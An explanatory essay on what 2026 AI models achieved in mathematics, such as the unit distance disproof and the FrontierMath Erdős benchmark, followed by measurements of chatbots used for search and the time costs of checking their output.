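On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For some fixed ε greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n dots in the plane with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs exactly one unit apart.

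The proof generalises Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Erdős used more and more primes within this one number system to get more steps of equal length. The model instead fixed the primes and used number systems of higher and higher dimension, then projected the points back onto the plane. The proof uses a known construction, the Golod–Shafarevich tower, to get an endless sequence of these systems in which the points don't become too thinly spread.

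OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof. Nine of them then published a simplified version, which they had verified themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In their worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised the exponent to 1.014114 (noted in Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best proven upper limit is still n^(4/3), so nobody knows the true maximum.

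Computers have also checked the argument, which took 18 pages in the original proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. That version has 14,831 lines and assumes two older theorems without proving them. Another Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep background result from first principles, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

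The theorem is therefore not in doubt. Outsiders know much less about how the model found it, because they saw only an edited version of its chain of thought, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, another of the nine, points out that looking only at this success ignores all the times an AI claimed a proof and was wrong.

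### How new was the idea?

The nine mathematicians disagree about how original the proof is. Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's proof. She also found closely related ideas in the literature that the model's paper didn't credit. Arul Shankar sees evidence that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample and had thought of raising the dimension, but found it intimidating. He warns that a finished proof always looks more obvious than it was.

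According to Bloom, a human discoverer would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know enough of the relevant theory to see that it could complete the disproof. Few people met even two of these conditions. A model trained on a wide range of texts and given enough time to pursue unlikely ideas may meet all four.

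Timothy Gowers of Cambridge suggests a way to measure the difficulty of such a proof. Suppose that an expert could reconstruct it from a series of hints containing k bits of information, followed by t units of work. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, so the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + t

The first hint here might be "look for a counterexample", which takes one bit if the only alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers would count it as more, because it was so surprising. A later hint would be to try number systems of increasing dimension. If 20 bits of hints were enough, there would be about a million series of hints to try, and with 40 bits about a trillion.

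Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short series of moves, though he says he is speculating wildly. He thinks Guth and Katz's solution to a related Erdős problem, on how few different distances there can be between n points, would need a much longer one. A system that recalls standard moves and tries many combinations could find proofs that need a short series long before it found any that need a long one.

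A repeat of the result suggests that more than one model could find this proof. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the problem for 15 rounds without internet access, carrying partial results and failed attempts forward. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea. This account comes from the system's developers, who already knew that the conjecture was false. That would have been a valuable hint if it reached the model.

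### One attempt at each of 68 problems

A company that announces only its successes gives no idea of how often its model fails. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult problems on his list that were open in August 2026. He picked problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. The resulting set, FrontierMath Erdős, contains 68 conjectures written in Lean.

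Epoch AI gave each model one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. The model had to produce a complete proof or disproof of the conjecture in Lean. It had no internet access but could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A program checked every submission in a separate environment that the model couldn't tamper with.

GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a valid argument but fail to write it in Lean.

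Adamczewski and Bloom also ran less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. The table combines these with the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

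Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small.

The successes clustered on a few problems. Astra solved Problem 74 every time, but it failed in all 172 attempts at 56 of the others. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate an average cost of about $10,000 per solution, based on $300 per attempt and a 3 per cent success rate. That average is useful to someone who would accept a solution to any problem on the list. Someone who needs a particular problem solved might pay $47, or spend thousands and get nothing.

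The variety among repeated successes is also some evidence against recall. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of Problem 74, and three among the four proofs of Problem 126. A model reconstructing one stored proof would be more likely to produce the same argument each time.

The September score was soon out of date as a measure of what AI could do. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

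### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing 372 by 4,000 wouldn't give a success rate, because a family can contain several results and the company chose what to include. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

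The reliability of the manuscripts varies. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof in late November. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but with some errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

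A Lean proof shows that a formal argument is valid, but a mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The written proof may also differ from the Lean code. In September OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge then found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the written proof. Hansen believes the code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

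It is also unclear how much of the Navier–Stokes solution was the model's own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge were using on a related problem. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. A correct proof is weaker evidence of a model's originality if people supplied the main idea, and a Lean proof can't show where the idea came from.

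OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, and their status differs:

- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** This widely used assumption in computer science puts a lower limit on the time needed to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI says that its model disproved it and that Lean confirmed the proof a day later. Three outside specialists, two of whom helped to formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the work but said that their participation wasn't a certification, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports.
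- **The Kakeya conjecture.** This concerns how little space a needle needs in order to point in every direction. Mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claims a proof for any number. It has released the model's output for experts to study.
- **Yang–Mills theory.** OpenAI claims to have proved that this theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It has not released the 1,147-page proof. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so nobody else can assess the claim.

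### New results from old ideas

A system can discover something new even if all its suggestions come from approximate retrieval, as long as a program, called a verifier, can pick out the good ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for solutions this way. A person writes a program that scores solutions to a problem. A language model proposes changes to code that constructs a solution, the scoring program tests the result, and the system keeps the most promising versions to use in later prompts.

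The nine dots show how this works on a small scale. A scoring program can count the pairs of dots that are one unit apart, so a row scores 8 and a square grid scores 12. A model that has read about honeycombs might suggest slanting the grid until neighbouring dots form equilateral triangles. That raises the score to 16, even if the suggestion came from a loose association.

A system that keeps each improvement it finds can reach results that it would almost never reach in a single attempt. Suppose a new record requires 20 successive improvements, and each proposal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the next one. The chance of getting all 20 right in a single run of 20 proposals is 1 in 10⁶⁰. If the system keeps each improvement when it appears, it needs about 20,000 proposals on average. After a few rounds, the prompt also contains code that nobody has written before, so the model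 can work with more than what it learned in training.

DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI in this way on 67 problems in several areas of mathematics, and Quanta Magazine reports that they rediscovered or improved known solutions. Rediscovering a solution is weak evidence that the model can do more than retrieve, since it may have read that solution. An improved solution can't have come from the literature, although the ideas behind it may have.

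The method works only on problems whose solutions a program can score. Adamczewski and Bloom note that most open problems require a proof of a general statement, so there is nothing to score until the proof is complete. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but it doesn't score how close an incorrect one is.

Price used a similar loop by hand on the Erdős problems, asking one chatbot for a proof and then asking a fresh copy to check it. A chatbot can accept a wrong proof, however, and Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the results himself. He and Barreto found mathematicians who would check them. Bloom complains that other people post AI proofs of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

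The unit distance proof is harder to explain as retrieval plus a verifier. Bubeck, who thinks the model reasons as a human would, told Quanta Magazine that humans don't use Lean. Shankar writes that in its chain of thought, the model moved quickly through a vast range of ideas, mostly for counterexamples, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. It looks like the model searched over candidates and judged its own attempts within a single chain of thought, but the published summary isn't enough to confirm this.

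### Unfamiliar tasks outside mathematics

In ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, players must discover the rules of interactive environments. In September 2026 ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on it, which differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9 per cent with one that had OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text available to the model as it works.

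ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the score to compare with other models. The 99.9 per cent score shows that much of the remaining failure depended on the surrounding software. Both scores are hard to explain as recall of stored answers, but they are less useful as a guide to research, where nobody has designed the problem to have a definite solution.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had already answered the questions in their own way. But the agents could evidently do the technical work without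 producing research that specialists would accept, and no program could have detected the problem.

### Stitching steps together and making leaps

Kambhampati accepts the mathematical results. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine when asked about the unit distance proof. He attributes the results to the fact that computers can often check answers in mathematics and programming, which gives developers a clear signal for training. A model trained this way doesn't have to learn a general method of reasoning, he argues. It can absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible result, which something else can then verify.

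This account predicts that models will do worse where nobody can check answers automatically, and the two research cases fit. It explains the unit distance proof less well. Combining familiar steps usually produces an argument that looks right but fails somewhere, because each step has to suit the particular problem. The model's proof was already valid before any outsider checked it. OpenAI may have discarded many invalid proofs first, and a full record of its attempts would help show how much selection took place.

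The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* summarises *LLMs can't jump*, a position paper by Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Zahavy argues that language models can't invent an explanation for which the existing language has no template. He accepts that they can draw conclusions from rules, find patterns in data, and choose the best of several known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease.

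Zahavy's main example is general relativity. When Einstein began work on the theory, Newton's physics fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Zahavy argues that a system trained to reduce its errors would have done the same, since it had no large error to correct. Einstein instead imagined how free fall would feel. Zahavy thinks this kind of insight requires physical experience, or at least a simulated world in which a model can experiment. He concedes that a language model could probably derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

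The mathematical results don't refute him, because a proof starts from axioms people have already accepted. But he generalises from very few discoveries, and most working scientists never make a leap of that kind either. He also concludes too quickly that the way a model learns limits what it can do afterwards. A model trained to reduce errors in its text may still be able to write out a thought experiment about a falling lift.

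Choosing which question to ask is a more ordinary kind of originality. FrontierMath Erdős doesn't test it, since Erdős and others supplied the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model, rather than anyone at the company, posed some of the questions answered in the October manuscripts, because those questions were so specific or went against expert opinion. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this.

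### What "retrieval" still rules out

If retrieval is defined narrowly as rebuilding existing answers, the unit distance proof and Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems are not retrieval, unless someone finds an older proof. Retrieval in this sense describes particular cases, such as the ten problems of October 2025, but not what these models do in general.

The broad definition of retrieval, which includes recombination, fits all of these results. It would also fit a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because nearly every proof, including those by people, combines earlier results.

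A definition between these two can still be wrong, so it is worth testing. One such definition might say that language models can find proofs that need only a short series of Gowers's hints, but will remain unable to find proofs that need a longer series. A model would refute this if it solved a major problem by inventing a new theory with no close precedent in the literature. Gowers doesn't expect such a limit to last. He thinks AI will soon solve many problems that mathematicians can't dismiss as easier than they looked. Kambhampati's version could also fail if models became as good at open-ended research as they are at proofs.

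The broad definition gives no reason to expect failure on unfamiliar cases, so the evidence for such failures has to come from counting them. Astra failed on 66 of the 68 problems within the budget, but nobody had to read the wrong proofs because the checking program accepted only valid ones. Mathematicians have to check the October manuscripts that have no Lean proofs themselves.

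## Language models as tools for looking things up

Far more people ask a chatbot for a fact, an explanation or advice than ask it to settle a conjecture. For these requests, a language model competes with an ordinary search engine. How much time it saves people depends on how often it is right and how long it takes them to find out when it is wrong.

### How much use is search?

OpenAI has the most data on this. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model, GPT-5 mini, used up to ten earlier messages as context to sort each message into one of 24 categories, so no researcher read anyone's conversations. The team compared the model's sorting with human judgments on a public set of chats. The sample covers only personal accounts and excludes minors,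 logged-out users and anyone who had opted out of sharing their messages for training.

In this scheme, "seeking information" means asking for facts that should be the same for everyone, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. A request for a personal training plan counts as practical guidance, which also includes tutoring and how-to advice. The table shows the percentage of messages on each main topic.

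| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29 | 29 |
| Seeking information | 14 | 24 |
| Writing | 36 | 24 |
| Technical help | 12 | 5 |
| Images and other media | 2 | 7 |

Total use also grew, from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Requests for information therefore rose about tenfold, from some 60 million a day to more than 600 million.

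Chatterji and colleagues consider these requests a very close substitute for web search, which would make search about a quarter of all use. People also use search engines for advice and explanations, and including practical guidance brings the figure to about half. The share therefore depends heavily on which requests count as search. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), information seeking was the most common use among undergraduates, but the category included requests to explain a concept, many of which OpenAI would probably count as tutoring.

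Practical guidance, writing and information seeking were still the leading uses in summer 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) quotes global figures from OpenAI's public dataset of 28.8 per cent for practical guidance, 28.1 per cent for writing and roughly a fifth for information seeking. Information seeking made up only 11 per cent of work-related messages, although OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks at work. All these figures exclude company accounts and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

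OpenAI's August update reports a shift "from asking to doing", meaning that people increasingly want ChatGPT to produce something instead of telling them something. But its main evidence compares work with leisure, and it gives no figures for change over time. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) found no such shift in 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over three years, the share seeking information fell only modestly, and the share handing over a task did not grow. The donors did paid online piecework, so they may not be typical of their countries.

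Much of the rest is writing, which matters for the argument about checking. About two thirds of the writing requests in OpenAI's 2025 study asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text that the user had supplied. Someone who wants a politer version of their own email can check the result by reading it once, because they already know what it should say, whereas someone who asks for a fact usually doesn't know the answer.

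### Answers from memory and answers from documents

A chatbot can answer a factual question from its weights, by approximate retrieval, or it can search the web and base its answer on the pages it finds, usually with links. MediaPost reports data from Semrush, a marketing software company, showing that the share of ChatGPT sessions with web search enabled varied between 15 and 66 per cent, and fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. Many answers that appear to come from a web search may therefore come from the model's weights.

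A language model's recall goes out of date because its weights contain nothing about events after training ended. It is also less reliable for rare facts than for common ones. A model that has only partly memorized a scholarly article may produce a reference to an article that doesn't exist, with a plausible title and authors.

Web search corrects many of a language model's mistakes but allows others. The search program may miss the right page or return one about a similar event. The page itself may be wrong. The model may misread the page, rely on what it learned in training instead, or cite the page for a claim it doesn't support. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2025 medical study in which 30 to 50 per cent of individual statements may have lacked adequate support in the sources cited.

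Some of these mistakes take longer to catch than others. A reader can expose an invented article in a minute by searching for its title. If the article is real but doesn't support the claim, the reader has to read it to find out. Giving a model web search can therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones take longer to find.

Legal research tools are a good example, since their makers sold them as a way to avoid invented court cases. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put about 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that search a database of real documents. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. The rate was between 17 and 33 per cent, depending on the product, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-4 answering from memory. Lawyers using these products still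 had to read the cases cited, because a genuine case might not support the answer. The rates can't be applied to the products lawyers use now.

### Compared with a search engine

Web search already made looking things up much faster. In an experiment published in 2014, Yan Chen, Grace YoungJoo Jeon and Yong-Mi Kim had people answer questions using either the web or a university library without web access. Web searches took about 7 minutes on average and library searches about 22, so the web saved about 15 minutes per question. A language model that halved the time of a web search would save only another three or four minutes.

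*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) compared how quickly and accurately people chose products with a search engine and with a language model. Ninety people in the United States each made five choices between two cars for an imaginary delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine built on Microsoft's Bing, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web. A choice took 3.4 minutes on average with the search engine and 1.6 with the model. On the first four choices, people were right 92 per cent of the time with the search engine and 95 per cent with the model, a difference that chance could easily explain.

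The researchers had picked the fifth choice because the model tended to get it wrong. The model gave one large car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Of the people using the model, 47 per cent chose correctly, against 93 per cent of those using the search engine. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked the model about it again, though it was unusually small for a large car. Afterwards the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

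People in this trial saved time largely because they didn't check the model's answers. If they had repeated every comparison on the search engine, they would have spent about five minutes on each choice, longer than with the search engine alone. Oman Observer's *AI addicts won't make better workers* (2026) asserts that filtering out ChatGPT's fabrications took more time than a keyword search. The column offers no measurements, and the trial suggests a different problem, that many users don't filter at all.

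A second experiment tried to draw 120 people's attention to doubtful numbers. The tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the difficult choice, 26 per cent of people were right without marks, 53 per cent with red marks, and 58 per cent when numbers with a high probability were also marked in green. People asked more follow-up questions mainly when the answer was wrong, so they spent little extra time rechecking correct answers. However, the researchers had arranged for the model's errors to have low probabilities, and the tool would mark an error in green if the model gave it a high probability.

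Models as old as GPT-3.5 are now outdated, and a current chatbot could look up the cargo space on the manufacturer's website. But trials with later models suggest that how people use the answers still matters. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some consulted GPT-4o or one of two other models from 2024, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine. Given the full description, the models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in only about a third of cases, no better than the control group. They often left out details that the model needed or did not follow its correct suggestions.

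In a series of experiments published in 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun found that people who had read a language model's summary of a topic then wrote shorter and less original advice about it than people who had followed web links. This is a real drawback for a student, but someone who only wants to know which car has more room would probably have wasted the time spent browsing.

### Audits of news answers

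News is hard for a chatbot because its training can't have included today's events. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Some assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

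The 45 per cent is not an error rate, because it includes answers that were factually right but had missing or misleading sources. The journalists found sourcing problems of this kind in 31 per cent of answers and major problems with accuracy in 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. The test used the free versions available in mid-2025.

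Suzgun and colleagues ran a narrower and more recent test. Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, they took new articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions per language each day about details in those articles, each with five possible answers. Six chatbots then answered all 2,100 questions with web search turned on. A chatbot made an error if it chose the wrong option or gave an answer in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

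| Model | Correct answers (%) | Responses with a link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 98.3 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4 | 96.2 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 86.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash got about one question in 22 wrong, and GPT-5 about one in 7. Links were a poor guide to which answers to trust. GPT-5 gave a link almost every time but was less accurate than Gemini 3 Pro, which gave fewer links. Gemini 3 Flash may have benefited from having written the questions, and access to the BBC's site differed between companies. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its responses, while GPT-5 hardly ever did. All these companies have since released newer models.

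The scores are also higher than an ordinary user should expect, because the models chose from a list of options, which real users don't supply. When the researchers switched off web search, models still got 51 to 61 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, so they could evidently rule out some options without having seen the news. On one day in April, the team asked the questions with and without the list. Average accuracy was 87 per cent with it and about 70 per cent without it.

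Most of the mistakes came from failing to find the right page. The team had three language models sort 1,497 errors by cause. In 39 per cent, the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in another 33 per cent it had found a relevant page with different details. Misreading the right page accounted for only 3 per cent. All three models agreed on barely half the cases, so these shares are rough. Still, a model with better reasoning but the same search program might not do much better on this test.

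Accuracy in Hindi was 79 per cent, about ten points below the next-lowest language. In one case, a BBC Hindi article said that Indians made up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from English sources that put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent. Checking the link wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the linked page gave the same figure as the answer.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a mistake. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a test in which researchers changed one detail in each question, such as who had done something or when, and added a sixth option for "insufficient information to answer". Models that had scored 88 to 96 per cent on the correct versions now scored between 19 per cent (GPT-5) and 70 per cent (Grok 4), while guessing would score about 17 per cent. The most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 per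 cent of the time. The model that noticed the most false details came only second in accuracy, so noticing the mistake did not guarantee a correct answer.

This is a serious weakness, since people often misremember what they are asking about. But the test had no human comparison. Someone who types the wrong name into a search engine may notice the right one in the results or pick a page that seems to confirm the error, and the study didn't measure how often either happens.

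### One fact or forty citations

How long an answer takes to check depends heavily on its form. One of the February questions asked which city had hosted the second round of American-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. If a chatbot names a city and links to a news report, the reader can confirm the answer in perhaps half a minute by finding the name in the report. If the name isn't there, the link doesn't support the answer, and the reader can run an ordinary search.

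Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a literature review and gets five pages with forty citations. To check a citation, she has to open the paper, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. At four minutes each, all forty take 160 minutes. If each citation independently has a 95 per cent chance of being sound, she should expect about two bad ones, and the chance that all forty are sound is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent.

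Checking only a sample saves time but gives weak protection. If two of the forty citations are wrong and she checks ten at random, she misses both with probability

(30 × 29) / (40 × 39) ≈ 0.56

More than half the time, then, she finds nothing wrong and may trust the rest. Even if she checks all forty, she still needs to do her own search to find important papers the summary left out.

The same summary takes much less time to check if she only wants to know what to read. She can spend half a minute on each title and abstract, 20 minutes in all, and drop the papers that don't exist or don't fit. A wrong description of a paper then does little harm, because she is going to read the paper anyway. GPT-5's rediscovery of forgotten solutions to Erdős problems was similarly useful because a mathematician could open each old paper and see whether it contained a proof.

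## When checking cancels the time saved

The same forty citations can take 20 minutes or 160 to check, depending on what the reader wants from them. So we can't tell from a model's error rate alone whether it saves time. The length of the task and the time needed to check the result matter as much, and a short calculation can combine all three.

### The break-even point

Let H be the time a task takes by hand, P the time spent prompting the model and waiting, and C the time spent checking the output. Let q be the chance that the person discards the output and does the task by hand after all. The average net time saved is

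H − (P + C + qH)

Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand. With a model, writing the prompt takes 5 minutes and checking the output takes 15, but three outputs in ten are useless and the person has to write those reports by hand. Each report then takes 5 + 15 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 minutes on average, which saves 22 minutes. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 63 minutes, which is 3 minutes longer than writing the report by hand.

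The model saves time only if

C < (1 − q)H − P

which in this example means a check of less than 37 minutes. A model that never failed would raise the limit to 55 minutes, so even perfect output wastes time if the user insists on an hour of checking.

The formula slightly understates the time saved, because people often repair a poor draft instead of starting again, and they can do other work while they wait. But it also leaves out the time lost when they accept an output that is wrong. That loss is eL on average, where e is the chance that a harmful error passes the check and L is the time needed to fix the damage, and it should be subtracted from the saving. If the damage takes ten hours to fix, the 22 minutes saved disappear once e reaches 22/600, or about 3.7 per cent. People also make mistakes when they work by hand, so e should be only the increase over their usual error rate, and it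 could be negative.

### Cheap and expensive checks

Checking a budget drawn up by a model can mean doing much of the work again, because the person who receives it has to find out where each figure came from. Someone who had drawn it up themselves would already know which figures came from the accounts and which were guesses. Fluent writing makes it harder to know where to look for errors. Glyph (2025) points out in *The Futzing Fraction* that people often judge whether a colleague knows a subject by listening for the right vocabulary. A model trained on the subject's literature uses that vocabulary even when its answer is wrong.

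Checking takes the least time when software does it. A test suite can check a program in seconds, but only for the faults that its tests cover. C is close to zero if a company already has the tests, but if a programmer has to write them for one small script, C includes that time. Links to sources and proof checkers such as Lean also reduce checking time, though neither removes it.

Expertise also lowers C. An accountant may notice an impossible tax rate at a glance, while a beginner has to look it up or misses it. Beginners also take longer to do the task by hand, so the people with the most time to save are often the worst at checking. Glyph describes a junior programmer who accepts a wrong explanation of how his company's system works and builds on it. When he later asks a senior colleague a question, she has to correct his misunderstanding before she can answer, so the checking takes up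 both people's time.

Some checks have no natural end. A reviewer can confirm that a marketing plan is consistent and mentions the right products, but could keep asking indefinitely whether it is the right plan. For such work, C depends on when the reviewer decides to stop.

### Trying again

Instead of giving up after one bad answer, people often change the prompt and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, they need 1/s attempts on average. Glyph's "futzing fraction" compares the total time this takes with the time needed by hand. In the letters used above, it is

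(P + C + E) / (sH)

where E is the fee for one attempt, converted into working time. If the fraction is above 1, the model costs more than it saves.

Glyph's example deliberately favors the model. A task takes 45 minutes by hand, or 5 minutes to prompt, 1 to wait and 5 to check with the model, and the fee is negligible. If half the attempts succeed, the average time per success, as a fraction of the time by hand, is 11 / (0.5 × 45), or about 0.49. It rises to 0.73 if one attempt in three succeeds, 0.98 for one in four and 1.22 for one in five.

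Without the fee, the fraction is below 1 exactly when a single attempt saves time, because s equals 1 − q. So if a model isn't worth trying once, it isn't worth trying repeatedly unless the odds of success improve between attempts. They may improve as the user corrects the prompt, but they may also get worse, since a model that failed because it lacked some information will probably fail again without it.

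Glyph expects people to misjudge these quantities, and he compares prompting to playing a slot machine. Users tend to remember the attempt that saved four hours and forget the ten-minute failures before it, so they may not notice that those failures took six hours in total. He recommends setting a time limit before starting. His numbers are invented, but experienced programmers in a 2025 trial did make this kind of mistake, thinking AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

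### OpenAI's estimates with and without review

OpenAI has made nearly the same calculation for its own models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks include a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

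The professionals estimated that these tasks took them an average of 404 minutes by hand. Reviewing took an average of 109 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much faster an expert would be with a model's help in three situations. In the first, nobody reviews the output. In the second, the expert reviews one attempt and does the task by hand unless the model's work is better than a human's. In the third, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is better.

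| Model | Model's work rated better | No review | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task. Adding 109 minutes for review and 0.61 × 404 minutes for redoing work brings the total for one attempt to about 360 minutes. The model alone is about 90 times faster than a person, but the whole process saves 44 minutes on nearly seven hours of work. The estimated cost advantage also shrinks, from a factor of 474 to 1.18 with one attempt and 1.63 with repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, repeated attempts would take more than twice as long as doing the work by hand.

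These estimates are too pessimistic in one respect, because they discard every output that isn't better than an expert's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 outputs that had lost. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker. In about 29 per cent of the ratings they judged it unfit for use, including 3 per cent in which they judged it catastrophic, for example for a wrong diagnosis. If users redid only the unfit work, q would fall from 61 per cent to 18 at most, and GPT-5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. The estimates also leave out the time that managers spend reviewing human work.

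In other respects these estimates are too optimistic. They don't count the time needed to write the prompts, which gave the models the full context of each task. A prompt that took more than 44 minutes to write would cancel the time saved by trying GPT-5 once. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42 per cent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers also acknowledge that the calculation ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

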